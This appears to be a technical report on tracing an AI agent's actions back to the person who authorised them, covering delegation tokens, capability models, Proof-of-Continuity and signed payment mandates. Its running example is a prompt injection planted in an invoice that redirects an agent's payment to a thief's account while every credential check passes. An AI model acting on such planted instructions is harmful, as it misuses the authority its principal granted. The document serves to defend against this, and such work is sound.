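# Verifying that an AI agent's outputs come from an authorised origin

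## What it would mean to trace an output to its origin

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a request by repeatedly choosing a step, calling a tool (such as a web search or a bank's payment interface) and reading the result until the task ends. Its outputs therefore include actions as well as text: messages, files, payments and changes to a program's code. The origin of an output consists of the principal (the person or organisation on whose authority the agent acted), the instruction, the model and the machine. Provenance is recorded evidence of where something came from and what happened to it on the way. Verifying an origin means checking that evidence afterwards without relying on the word of the operator (whoever runs the agent).

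Agents already buy things, send emails and run code. When one of them does harm, investigators have to find out which system was responsible and whose authority it was using. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes this need, but says it is too early to tell whether the proposed methods would work at scale. Attribution can take days even for the company whose agents did the harm. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed an intrusion on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI connected its own agents to it on 20 July, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*. Standards are also at an early stage. NIST, the US standards institute, published a concept paper on agent identity in February 2026 and received around 650 responses. According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*,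 NIST is still looking for baseline requirements, such as how to tell an agent from a person and how to establish who delegated to it.

Suppose Ana tells an agent to pay invoice 17 from supplier S, up to 400 euros. The agent starts a second agent, called a sub-agent, to read the invoice, and then calls a bank tool. Somebody has planted a line in the invoice file with a different account number, and 390 euros go to that account.

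### Five questions about one payment

Asking whether the payment "really came from Ana" runs together five questions, each of which needs its own evidence:

1. Who authorised it? Does the permission behind the bank call lead back to Ana through every program that passed it on?
2. What did she ask for? Does a fixed version of her request survive, and does it cover a payment to this account?
3. Which inputs caused it? The agent had Ana's request, the genuine lines of the invoice, the planted line and whatever the sub-agent reported. Which of these settled the account number?
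4. Which model on which machine produced it? Was it the model that the operator advertises, with the advertised settings, or some other?
5. Is the record of the steps true and complete? Could anyone have changed an entry or left one out before Ana or the bank saw it?

A record can identify whose authority an agent used without showing what the agent was told to do. In August 2026 NIST warned that people were letting agents work through their existing accounts. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi firm explores security concerns as AI agents act* (2026) explains that if an agent opens a database and changes a file this way, the logs may show only that the employee's credentials were used, not which actions the employee requested and which the agent chose.

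What caused an output is another separate question. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works on recording what agents do, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish what happened in a run, what influenced the outcome, and what evidence supports it. A false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without being evidence for anything. Order in time is also weak evidence of causation. If the sub-agent read the invoice before the money moved, that does not establish that the payment depended on the reading.

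Authority and causation are separate problems, though it seems one record could hold both, which is a reason to build one system rather than two. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) comes close to treating them as a single problem. It describes provenance as a graph whose links include "acted on behalf of", and following those links back from the sub-agent to the agent to the human yields exactly the chain of delegation. But a link showing that the sub-agent worked for Ana's agent doesn't show which line of which document supplied the account number. Tracing that takes a different kind of link, and usually a different test.

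*Right to History* (2026) divides the problem differently, into knowing what happened, proving it to third parties, and checking that the actions stayed within authorised bounds. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) also begins from a single action such as a payment, but its first question is whether the organisation knows that the agent exists, because an agent that never presents itself escapes every identity check, policy and log. That question matters a great deal to a company trying to govern its agents, but less to someone who starts from an output, as Ana does when she sees the payment on her bank statement and wants to trace it back.

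The quality of a record can also vary from entry to entry. Wang and colleagues distinguish entries that the surrounding software recorded as the step ran, entries that a person or model inferred later, and entries in which the agent reported on itself. They rate self-reports as the weakest because a citation that an agent generates may not support the claim beside it. Anyone relying on a log entry therefore also needs to know what wrote it.

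### Who checks, and whom they cannot trust

Ana has to distrust the company that runs her agent, since that company writes the logs and has a reason to avoid blame. *VET Your Agent* (2025) formalises this distrust. A verifier should accept an output only if some valid execution trace of the agent contains it, either as text or as an input to a tool. The scheme is sound if no cheating host with realistic computing power can make the verifier accept an inauthentic output, except with negligible probability. This definition doesn't cover the contents of the invoice, so a run in which the agent faithfully read a planted line would still have a valid trace.

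The bank, by contrast, sees a request and a credential, and must distrust both the caller and the credential's issuer. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose that each AI instance carry a signed token stating what it may do, for example authorise purchases up to 100 dollars. The bank would check the token's signature and scope, and would not need to know whether two instances are "the same" agent. A new kind of legal entity with identifiable human owners would stand behind the token. A token with a 400-euro spending limit would allow a 390-euro payment to any payee.

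The check also works only if the bank accepts the issuer. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a report on standards and gaps that draws on about 80 sources, finds that a service in another organisation typically has no prior reason to trust the issuer, shares no vocabulary with it for the permissions in the token, and cannot confirm that the delegation on the other side was legitimate.

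An auditor arrives later and has to distrust whoever kept the record, who is often also the party under audit. Wang and colleagues found that the descriptions of the tracing systems they reviewed did not report signing or any protection against later changes, so a trace from such a system is only as trustworthy as its holder. Their review was curated, not exhaustive, so better-protected systems may exist outside it. A court has to distrust everybody, including Ana, because she might have ordered the payment and regretted it. It also has to apply a law of delegation that, as speakers noted at an industry panel covered by Biometric Update, grew up around human representatives such as estate agents.

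### Hashes, keys and signatures

Much of the evidence these verifiers can hope to get rests on two operations. The first is hashing, in which a program computes a short value of fixed length, called a hash, from any data. Changing one digit of the data changes the hash, and with a sound hash function nobody can in practice find other data that gives the same one. If Ana keeps the hash of the invoice file as it arrived, anyone who later receives a file can recompute the hash and check whether it is the same file. This check can't detect a fraudulent line that was in the file from the start, because a program can hash a doctored invoice just as it can any other.

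A digital signature ties data to a key. The signer holds two mathematically linked values: a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. For a message m, signing computes

s = Sign(private key, m)

and checking computes

Verify(public key, m, s)

which succeeds only if someone with the matching private key made s for exactly that m. If a thief changes the account number in m after the signing, the check fails.

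A successful check therefore proves only that someone, or some program, had control of the private key, not that the message is true or that the key's owner wanted it sent. In *Why Digital Signatures Are Not Signatures* (2000), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier imagined a trial in which Alice agrees that her key signed a document but says she never saw it, and the expert witness has to concede that a program could have signed it without her knowledge. Schneier's remedy was a small trusted device with its own screen and keyboard, though he added that displaying a word-processor file on it would bring back some of the software that lets viruses in. When an agent does the signing, the signature is even weaker evidence of what the key's owner wanted. Schneier worried about a computer that signs something other than what Alice sees on her screen, whereas Ana deliberately lets the agent choose what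 to send and may see nothing before it goes.

A case from software distribution shows the difference in practice. SLSA is a framework for signed statements about how a software package was built. In May 2026 an attacker ran malicious code inside the trusted repository of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, and poisoned a cache that the project's legitimate release process later loaded. The code then took a publishing token from that process's memory. According to SLSA (2026), 84 malicious packages went out with provenance pointing to the correct repository and workflow. The SANS Internet Storm Center described it as the first documented attack on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, to ship malware with valid provenance at SLSA's Build Level 3. The security company StepSecurity, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*, said that this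 kind of provenance confirms which pipeline made a package, but not whether the pipeline was behaving as intended. The attack closely resembles Ana's case, where the agent corresponds to the release process and the invoice to the poisoned cache.

The bank also needs to know that a public key is Ana's. Someone else can sign a statement saying so, but then the bank needs that signer's public key, and so on. The chain ends at a root of trust, which one definition in NIST's *roots of trust* glossary entry describes as "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". It might be the key of an authority that issues certificates, or a key that a manufacturer put into a chip. No signature further along the chain is more trustworthy than this starting point, and different verifiers may accept different starting points.

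### Why agents are harder to trace than people or ordinary programs

Systems for identifying people depend on a persistent body, device or secret that belongs to one individual. Otsuka and colleagues argue that agents have no equivalent, for three main reasons. First, anyone with access can copy a model, a software image or an access key, and the copies are cryptographically identical. Second, the same model may give different outputs on the same input, so behaviour does not identify an agent. Third, many agents keep no state between sessions, and some start, make one tool call and end.

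Variation between runs sets agents apart from ordinary programs more than copying or short lives do, since ordinary programs have both. If a conventional payment script had sent Ana's 390 euros, an investigator with the code and the invoice could usually run it again and watch it do the same thing. If the agent paid the right account on a second run, that would not show that it had done so on the first. The investigator could also read the script's rules in its code, while the agent's next step depends on whatever text it has just taken in.

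The claim about missing state also needs some qualification. *Trust by design* (Wee, 2026) cites the European Data Protection Supervisor's description of agentic systems as retaining memory across sessions. Memory gives an investigator something to examine, but it also adds inputs, because a note the agent stored weeks earlier could affect today's payment.

Part of the confusion comes from the word "identity", which Otsuka and colleagues split into four:

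| Identity | What it picks out | Typical evidence | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | the trained weights and architecture | a hash of the weights, or a published description | until retraining |
| Agent | one configuration: standing instructions, persona, tools | a hash of the instructions, or an "agent card" that lists its skills | a session or task |
| Workload | one running process on one machine | a short-lived certificate | very briefly |
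| Delegated | authority that comes from a person or organisation | a token | as long as the grant |

Ana's agent and its sub-agent could use the same model and still be separate workloads with separate permissions. Proving one kind of identity does not prove another. A workload certificate shows that a known process is at the other end of the connection, but does not guarantee what that process will do.

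Arbel and colleagues add harder cases, in which an agent spawns a swarm of copies, works with models from several companies, or has its model and instructions replaced piece by piece until it is unclear whether it is still the same agent. They separate "thin" identity, which ties each action to a human principal, from "thick" identity, which sorts AI systems into stable units with coherent goals. They care about thick identity because they want the law to sanction AI agents directly, and sanctioning the wrong agent deters nothing. For tracing a payment, thin identity and a reliable label for the running process probably provide most of what is needed. Tracing it doesn't require deciding whether Ana's sub-agent was "really" the same agent as the one she spoke to.

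Some of the difficulty also comes from how organisations run agents rather than from what agents are. Otsuka and colleagues cite an industry survey in which 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared access keys. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends unique identifiers, time-limited credentials that are narrow in scope and that the agent cannot transfer, and fresh checks whenever the agent or its model changes. These measures would help with shared keys and gradual replacement, but they would not make the agent's next action more predictable.

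### Where provenance stops

Otsuka and colleagues argue that provenance can show where an agent came from and how someone built it, but not why it acts as it does or whether its behaviour matches what the principal intended. In their example, text in an agent's inputs has hijacked it (an attack known as prompt injection). Protected hardware runs the agent exactly as loaded, and a cryptographic proof correctly shows that it had permission to open the database. The agent passes every check but uses that permission to steal the data. They call it a category error to infer from correct cryptography that the action was right, and they doubt that more engineering alone will solve the problem.

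This seems right about purposes but too strong about causes. "Why did the money go to that account?" can mean "Which input made the difference?", and an investigator can test that. They can remove the planted line and rerun the agent, many times if the outputs vary, or track how data moved through the run. Wang and colleagues class the results as inferred, because no log entry can show that the outcome would have been different without a given input, but such inferences can still be good evidence.

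Tracing the payment to its origin can also mean establishing whether the agent was trying to do what Ana wanted, and the evidence for that is much weaker. The agent's stated reasons do not settle it, since a reasoning trace is text the model produced, not an observation of the computation behind the payment. The record of what Ana wanted is also incomplete, because she named an invoice, a supplier and a limit but no account number. How much of her intention a bank could check depends partly on how much of it she recorded in a form that could be sent with the payment.

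## Carrying authority from one step to the next

Ana's permission passes through the agent and then the bank tool, a separate program, before it reaches the bank. Each time one program passes work or authority to the next is a hop, and the series of hops is a delegation chain. The bank sees only the last hop, so it has to decide whether to accept the call from what arrives with it, usually a credential for the calling program and a token that describes the permission.

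### Identifying the calling program

A running program can prove its identity with a workload credential. Otsuka and colleagues consider SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) and the related WIMSE work the most mature option. In SPIFFE, an issuing authority checks properties of the process requesting a credential, then gives it a short-lived certificate or signed token. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, is extending the idea to programs that work across several systems through its WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) working group. WIMSE identifies a workload by a URI, a structured name like a web address. An IETF (2026) draft on agent authentication describes this name as unique within a trust domain, roughly the systems that rely on the same issuing authority. The program also signs with a private key tied to the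 credential, so a thief who copies only the credential can't use it.

The bank can therefore learn that its caller is a process named, say, bank-tool, in the domain of the company that runs Ana's agent, but not whose money the process may move. The July version of the IETF draft treats an AI agent as a workload and leaves the user to delegate authority to it separately.

Some agents have no credential of their own. At WIMSE's July 2026 session, Karthik Rampalli described sub-agents that act with the credentials of the agent that started them, so every request appears to the recipient to come from the parent. According to the IETF notes, one participant asked how agents could share a credential that requires a private key. The likely answer is that a sub-agent may run inside the parent's process or get the parent to sign for it, in which case the recipient can't use the key to tell them apart.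 Another participant doubted that every agent is a workload, since some have only a client name and a shared secret.

### What the token carries after several hops

Programs usually pass permission along in an OAuth token. OAuth is the system behind most screens that ask a user to let an app into an account. An authorization server issues the app a token with a scope, which is a list of what the app may do. RFC 8693, the token exchange standard, lets a program trade a token it has received for a new one to use at the next service. The program presents a subject token, which identifies the party it acts for, and can add an actor token, which identifies the party that will act. The server checks both and issues a new signed token that names the two parties.

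In Ana's case the steps could go like this. Ana approves payments, and the server issues a token with her as the subject. When the agent exchanges that token, the new one still has Ana as the subject but adds an "act" claim that names the agent. When the bank tool becomes the actor, the server puts the tool's name on the outside and keeps the agent's name inside:

```
{
  "sub": "ana",
  "scope": "payments",
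  "act": {
    "sub": "bank-tool",
    "act": { "sub": "ana-agent" }
  }
}
```

The bank can read three names from this token, but under the standard it should rely on only two of them. When making access decisions, a recipient may consider the top-level claims and the current actor, but earlier actors are "informational only", according to the rule quoted in *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*. That 2026 note also points out that a dishonest intermediary with tokens from two different chains may be able to get a properly signed token for a chain that never happened.

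| What the bank may want to know | What it can get from the token |
|---|---|
| On whose behalf is this? | Ana, if the bank trusts the issuer |
| Who is calling now? | the bank tool |
| Who acted before that? | a name, which the bank should not use to decide access |
| What could each earlier actor do? | nothing, only the present scope |
| Did each hop pass on less authority, or more? | nothing |
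| Which invoice, payee and amount did Ana mean? | nothing, unless the scope includes them |

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also object, in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, that the act claim captures only each actor's identity and not its permissions. *OAuth Actor Receipts* explains that, without separately signed evidence for the earlier hops, the recipient relies on the current issuer to have preserved the chain faithfully. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that OAuth handles one hop well, but that there is no deployed standard for verifying a longer chain.

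The sub-agent that read the invoice does not appear in the token. It returned text to the agent but never called the bank, so it was not part of this chain of authority.

### Narrowing the permission on the way

A delegation chain is safe only if each hop passes on the same authority it received or less. Security engineers call this narrowing attenuation. With ordinary tokens, the issuer's own policy often enforces attenuation. Reece (2026) objects in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* that a recipient elsewhere can't confirm it from the token alone. Banning further delegation isn't a good fix either. Bucci, Caballero and Karp warn in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* that programs that can't pass on a reduced permission end up sharing credentials and holding more privilege than they need.

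Macaroons, a token design from 2014, build the narrowing into the token. They use a keyed hash, MAC(k, m), a short value that only someone with the secret key k can compute for the data m. Suppose the bank has a secret key K and gives Ana a macaroon with the value

t₀ = MAC(K, identifier)

Ana adds the restriction "at most 400 euros" and computes a new value, using the old one as the key. The agent then does the same with "before Friday":

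t₁ = MAC(t₀, "at most 400 euros")
t₂ = MAC(t₁, "before Friday")

The bank tool receives the identifier, both restrictions and t₂, but neither t₀ nor t₁. It can add another restriction by using t₂ as a key. To remove "before Friday" it would need t₁, which it can't work out from t₂. The bank recomputes the series from K and checks that the result matches and that the payment meets every restriction.

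A holder can therefore narrow a macaroon without going back to the issuer, and a later holder can't undo the change. However, the verifier needs K to check the macaroon, which makes the basic design awkward when the verifier belongs to another organisation. A macaroon also works for whoever holds it. *Proof-of-Continuity* (Gallo, 2026) notes that a holder can present it outside the task that produced it unless one of the restrictions ties it to a particular request. If the bank tool kept Ana's macaroon and used it on Thursday for somebody else's invoice, both restrictions would still be met.

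### Where the standards work stands

Several groups are trying to make the chain itself checkable, but this work is at an early stage. Most of it exists as Internet-Drafts, working documents that lapse after six months unless revised. George Fletcher, a member of the IETF's OAuth group, used Claude to search for drafts on agents and delegation and found 32 from the previous six months, seven of them about the mechanics of delegation. In the discussion that followed, recorded in the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), Bjorn Hjelm objected that people were proposing solutions without having agreed on the problem. Pieter Kasselman expected some fixes to existing OAuth deployments soon, and an infrastructure replacement that could take nearly a decade.

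*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for recording who acted. The June draft gives each workflow a fixed identifier and offers two kinds of evidence. In a "declared" chain, the authorization server attests to the sequence of actors. In a "verified" chain, each actor also signs its own step, and a running cryptographic commitment ties that step to the ones before it. An auditor could then use more than the server's record to check that the agent took part.

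Either kind can disclose the full chain, a selected part of it or only the current actor. One reason to hide part of the chain is privacy. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, worries that services could link a person's activities through the identifiers their agents carry, and so learn of an illness or a job search. But Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that a bank that sees only the current actor can't apply a rule about who acted earlier.

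Reece's August draft covers delegation between organisations and sets out ten requirements without choosing a mechanism. A recipient should be able to verify from the conveyed authority alone that no hop had more authority than the one before, and that no intermediary changed the principal. The recipient should permit an action only if the agent's authority and the principal's own entitlements both cover it. It should also be able to decide without calling the originating organisation, because such calls are slow and reveal to that organisation where its agents are active.

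Some of these goals conflict. If the bank checks a request without contacting anyone, it may not know that Ana withdrew her permission a minute ago. Reece therefore asks that the bank store revocation data and refuse the request if the data are older than a set limit. The bank also needs a root of trust for a company it has never dealt with. Reece argues that no mechanism removes this initial act of trust, though the two sides need to do it only once.

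In July the WIMSE chairs planned to ask their group whether to adopt the draft on agent authentication. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) had proposed separate work on auditing. According to Flanagan, participants at IETF 127 in San Francisco were still discussing how the identity of a piece of software differs from that of one running instance. A common standard for multi-hop chains therefore seems unlikely soon.

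### The confused deputy

Even a perfect list of actors would not prevent a failure that Norm Hardy described in 1988. A FORTRAN compiler had permission to write in a system directory called SYSX, because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file, (SYSX)BILL, which that user had no right to change. The compiler opened the file with its own permission and overwrote it.

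Hardy called such a program a confused deputy. Gallo defines the condition using a user U, a deputy D and a privilege (o, r), which is permission to perform operation o on resource r. The condition occurs when U lacks the privilege, D has it, and D performs o on r as a result of a request from U. In Hardy's case every permission was genuine, and the fault was that the compiler used authority it held for one purpose to serve a request outside that purpose.

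One remedy is a capability, a reference that both identifies an object and carries the authority to use it. If the compiler had required a capability for the output file instead of a name, this user could not have provided one for BILL. Gallo accepts that capabilities rule out the classic, single-step case, but he is concerned about longer chains, in which a program may store a capability or token and later use it for another task.

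In *Provenance Identity Continuity (PIC)*, Gallo and Radesca (2026) give an example with only one user. Alice lets an online service back up all her files every night. She later asks it to summarise one document and send the summary to a colleague. The service uses the backup token by mistake, reads all her files and sends out a summary of them. The backup token and the token for the summary task are both Alice's, and the service is entitled to hold both, so a check that it holds a valid token for those files would pass.

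### Proof-of-Continuity

Gallo's July 2026 paper proposes to tie authority to the run that it belongs to. Each principal p has a set of privileges, Priv(p). When p asks for something, p selects some of them for this task, and the selection is the origin authority context C₀. If Bob may read and write a book but asks only for an edit, C₀ could contain (write, book) and nothing else. The run that follows is a chain of steps s, each with its own authority context:

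(s₀, C₀) → (s₁, C₁) → … → (sₙ, Cₙ)

A move from one step to the next is valid only if

PoR(sᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) and Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ

The sign ⊆ means that every privilege in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. PoR stands for proof of relationship, which is evidence that step i+1 continues step i in the same run. A chain has proof of continuity if every neighbouring pair of steps meets both conditions. The last step may use a privilege only if that privilege is in every context in the chain. Since contexts never gain privileges from one step to the next, this is the same as being in Cₙ.

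The paper's safety theorem follows from Cₙ ⊆ Cₙ₋₁ ⊆ … ⊆ C₀. A privilege that C₀ lacks can't be in Cₙ, and a privilege dropped at one step can't return at a later one.

The subset condition isn't enough, because a program could take a context from one run and attach it to a step from another. Bucci and colleagues describe a deployed system that signed the permissions and the request as separate documents, which let an attacker attach a different request to valid permissions. The designers fixed this with one signature over both. Proof of relationship has to prevent such substitution at every hop, sometimes before the next program is known. For example, an agent may queue a job for a process that doesn't exist yet, so it can't always tie the permission to that process's key in advance.

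C₀ also has to include actions that the requester may cause but may not perform directly. Ana has no access to the bank's ledger, but she may cause a payment from her own account, and a payment service that carries it out is a legitimate delegate. The compiler's writes to its statistics file belong to a separate chain that starts with the compiler itself. The model forbids the compiler from writing to BILL because a user named it, when that user had no right to cause the write.

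When two services describe permissions differently, a translation T has to connect them, and the condition becomes Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ T(Cᵢ). Gallo takes T as given and counts an overly permissive T as an error of policy, not a breach of continuity.

### Why possession cannot separate two runs

Let ℓ stand for an action's lineage, the linked series of steps that led to it. Gallo describes an event as (o, r, ℓ): an operation, a resource and a lineage. A policy A is possession-based if its answer never depends on ℓ, so that

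A(o, r, ℓ) = Ā(o, r)

for some rule Ā that takes only the operation and the resource. Now take two events with the same operation and resource but different lineages, such as reading all of Alice's files for the backup (ℓ) and reading them for the summary (ℓ′). Then

A(o, r, ℓ) = Ā(o, r) = A(o, r, ℓ′)

A policy can allow the backup and refuse the summary only if it depends on some fact that differs between their lineages. Gallo observes that engineers already add such facts when they put a one-time number, a timestamp or an intended recipient into a token and check it. Tying a token to the holder's key does not by itself solve the problem, because the online service is the rightful holder of both of Alice's tokens.

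This leads to the trade-off theorem, which concerns three properties:

- Lineage-invariant authorisation: the decision depends on the authority a program possesses, and not on the lineage of the action.
- Authority mixing: a program may hold a request's context C₀ together with an independent source of authority C_D, where some (o, r) is in C_D but not in C₀.
- Confused-deputy safety: no request whose C₀ lacks (o, r) can cause a later program to use (o, r) with authority from elsewhere.

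No system can have all three properties. Suppose one did. Authority mixing allows a program D with (o, r) in C_D but not in C₀. If a request leads D to attempt (o, r), the system allows it, because D has the privilege and the decision can't depend on where the attempt came from. The request has then caused D to use a privilege outside C₀, which contradicts confused-deputy safety.

Authority mixing, safety and lineage-invariance cannot all be kept. Without authority mixing, a service could hold no privileges of its own while it handled requests, which Gallo considers impractical. Giving up safety would mean accepting the attack. He therefore gives up lineage-invariance and uses Proof-of-Continuity to supply the missing information.

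### What the theorems leave to the engineers

The proofs are short because the results follow almost directly from the definitions. A rule that ignores lineage can't give different answers for different lineages, and a set that never grows can't gain a member. The trade-off also requires that programs can use the authority they possess, which the three definitions don't state. Without that premise, a system that refused every request would be a counterexample, because it would be lineage-invariant, could let programs hold any authority and would never have a confused deputy. Gallo assumes the premise in his general account of possession, and it's true of any useful system, so it is easy to add.

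More importantly, the argument shows only that a policy needs some information about lineage, not that it needs the whole chain. For Alice's files, a single label, "backup" or "summary", would be enough if the service couldn't forge or swap it. Gallo recognises that existing fixes of this sort work locally, but he argues for the full chain because they don't establish continuity back to the origin across many hops. That's a reasonable engineering argument for long chains between organisations, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

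The paper's final theorem states that a confused deputy is impossible in any valid execution. The theorem is limited to valid executions because a program can still attempt the forbidden action, which a correct checker would then reject. Gallo assumes that nobody can forge the proof of relationship and that the checker is sound. He leaves the construction of that proof to other work, which might use protected hardware or signed credentials. In their April 2026 talk, Gallo and Radesca showed a prototype and announced a paper that would test the model in practice. They also called the confused deputy "inexpressible" under their model, a claim that depends on the same assumptions. Both co-founded Nitro Agility, the company that promotes the protocol.

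Gallo acknowledges another gap, which seems the most serious one for AI agents. The model restricts authority within a chain but does not determine when a program may start a new one. Suppose Ana's agent also holds a credential from its operator for paying software subscriptions. The planted line in the invoice could lead the agent to start a new task in its own name and pay the thief from the operator's account. No context in Ana's chain would have gained authority, and the new chain would look valid from its first step. To catch this, a checker would need to establish that Ana's invoice caused the payment. The agent can't certify that itself, because the attacker has misled it.

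Reece, approaching the problem through standards, reaches a similar limit. His requirements assume that the agent can use only delegated authority. If the agent can also reach the principal's passwords or open sessions, a successful check confirms that the delegation it presented was valid, but not that the agent acted under that delegation. The practical remedy is for the operator to set up the system so that the agent has no access to those other credentials, but no token can prove that the operator has done so.

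Gallo's model also covers only a single line of steps, whereas agents often split work and combine the results. Ana's agent sends the sub-agent to read the invoice, takes back its report and then calls the bank tool. Her authority passes from the agent to both the sub-agent and the bank tool, but the account number comes back from the sub-agent and then goes to the bank tool. Gallo expects the model to extend to such branching graphs but leaves that for later. The draft by Prasad and colleagues also excludes rules for merging branches. Tracking the account number would need something more like information-flow labels, which travel with data instead of authority.

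Gallo also leaves open what revocation should stop. If Ana cancels while the bank tool is working, a system could block only new steps, cancel permissions that programs already hold, or stop the entire run. The choice could determine whether a payment goes through.

### The invoice, worked twice

If every link is unforgeable, the bank checks the whole chain, and the agent has no credentials beyond those Ana gave it, then the outcome depends on C₀.

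Suppose Ana grants payments of up to 400 euros to S's account only:

C₀ = {(pay x, account of S) : x ≤ 400}

The agent reads the planted line and asks the bank tool to pay 390 euros to the thief's account. The privilege to make that payment isn't in C₀, so it can't be in the context that reaches the bank, and the bank refuses. Nobody had to detect the planted line or work out why the agent followed it. Similarly, in Gallo's own example, an agent that may only summarise a document can read instructions to delete files and even try to follow them, but the deletion isn't a valid continuation of the request.

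The refusal requires C₀ to identify S's account independently of the invoice. If C₀ contains only the supplier's name, a program has to look up the account number. If it takes that number from the doctored invoice, the thief's account will be treated as S's. In Gallo's terms, the translation T is faulty, so the theorems still hold but the money goes to the thief. The bank would need to get the account number from a source the thief couldn't edit, such as a payee Ana had saved earlier.

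Suppose instead that Ana allows any payee up to the same amount:

C₀ = {(pay x, any account) : x ≤ 400}

The agent again asks to send 390 euros to the thief. The payment is in C₀, and it can stay in the context at every later hop without breaking the subset condition. The links are also genuine, since the agent was working on Ana's request and the bank tool was continuing the agent's step, so the bank pays. Reece's double check on the agent's authority and Ana's entitlements passes too, because Ana may pay anyone from her own account.

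By Gallo's definition this isn't a confused deputy, because the agent used only privileges that Ana held and had included in C₀. Bucci and colleagues use the wider term "confused deputy 2.0" for a crafted input that redirects an agent without breaking any access rule. Authority passed unbroken from Ana to the bank, but the agent no longer acted on her intention. Gallo and Radesca allow for this by treating intent as a necessary starting assumption of their model and accepting that a program with valid authority may still, within its boundaries, do something quite different from what was intended.

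A wide grant also does not limit repetition, because C₀ is a set of permitted actions and the subset condition does not count how often a program uses them. If Ana meant to allow 400 euros in total, two payments of 390 euros would each pass. To prevent this, the bank would have to keep a running total or accept the permission only once.

Ana should probably grant less for a known invoice from a regular supplier. But people also use agents for tasks where they can't name the payee beforehand, such as finding and booking a cheap hotel, and these tasks need some wide permission at the start. Narrowing it later helps only if the party that narrows it has not already been misled by the attack. If the agent reads the planted line and then restricts its own permission to the thief's account, every context still lies within the one before. A mandate, a signed statement of what Ana allows, could fix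 the payee before the agent opens the invoice, but Ana would have to get S's account number from somewhere else before she signed.

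## Signed instructions and proofs that an action obeys them

A bank can compare a payment request with a mandate. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, specifies what a mandate contains, who signs it and who has to check it. The documentation now describes version 0.2, and work on the standard continues in the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards.

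One of AP2's principles is "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action", meaning that a payment should rest on something the user signed and not on a reading of what a language model produced. (A separate specification is also called Verifiable Intent.)

### Approving a finished order

AP2 splits the authorisation into two documents. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the agent shows it to the merchant. A payment mandate covers the payment, and the agent shows it to a credential provider, such as a digital wallet that holds Ana's card details.

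AP2 started with cards and lists real-time bank transfers among its plans. So suppose that supplier S sells through AP2 and Ana pays invoice 17 by card. If she is there to approve the payment, it goes like this:

1. The agent agrees an order with S, and S signs a checkout that lists the items and the price.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", for example a screen in Ana's wallet app. No language model may run this part.
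3. The trusted surface shows Ana the contents, confirms her identity (perhaps by fingerprint) and signs both mandates. Each one contains a hash of S's checkout.
4. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and releases a payment token for this purchase.
5. S checks that the hash in the checkout mandate matches the checkout it signed. Its payment processor checks the payment mandate and takes the money, and both return signed receipts.

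AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires deterministic code for all of these checks, because its threat model treats any agent in the exchange as a potential attacker.

### Setting limits for a later purchase

If Ana wants the agent to buy something while she is away, she approves an "open" mandate, which contains limits instead of a finished order. It also contains the agent's public key and preferably an early expiry time. When the agent finds an order, it writes a "closed" mandate for that order, signs it with its private key and sends both mandates. The closed mandate includes a hash of the open one, so nobody can pair it with an open mandate that has looser limits.

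| | Ana is present | Ana is absent |
|---|---|---|
| What Ana approves | one finished order and its payment | limits on a later order and payment |
| Who signs the final order | the trusted surface | the agent |
| What the merchant and credential provider check | the signature, and the match with the order | both signatures, the match, and every limit |

Before version 0.2, AP2 had a separate Intent Mandate for purchases in the user's absence. The open checkout mandate can now restrict merchants and items, and the open payment mandate can restrict payees, amounts, payment methods, dates, and how often the agent may pay. For Ana's invoice, two of the limits could look like this:

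```
{ "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
  "allowed": [ { "id": "supplier-s", "name": "S" } ] }

{ "type": "payment.amount_range",
  "max": 40000, "currency": "EUR" }
```

If the planted line leads the agent to request a payment to the thief, the credential provider has to refuse, because the thief isn't on the list of payees. With only the amount limit, the payment would go through, as it did under the wide grant in the previous section. The list names a merchant, not a bank account, so finding S's real account is still a problem.

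A checker that doesn't recognise a type of limit must count that limit as failed. It can also ask for Ana to come back and approve the finished order. Even a recognised limit can cause errors if two programs interpret it differently. AP2's documentation defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, but the example beside the definition gives a maximum of 100.50. If one program follows the definition and another follows the example, their maximums could differ by a factor of 100.

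The agent also drafts the mandate. If it has already read the doctored invoice, the mandate may name the wrong payee, and Ana's protection then depends on her noticing the error on the screen.

Repeated payments are harder to prevent. AP2 forbids the agent from presenting a second order under the same open mandate unless it has a signed rejection of the first. A hijacked agent might well ignore that rule, so the documentation suggests letting the agent use the signing key only through ordinary code that checks each mandate before signing. Credential providers and payment networks may also reject overlapping mandates, but AP2 doesn't require them to. For an agent that pays regularly, Ana can set a total budget, which the checker has to track.

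### Who holds the signing key

Under AP2, Ana may not control the key that signs her mandate. Her wallet can sign with a digital credential from an issuer that merchants and credential providers already trust, or the company that provides the agent can show her the mandate's contents and sign with its own key.

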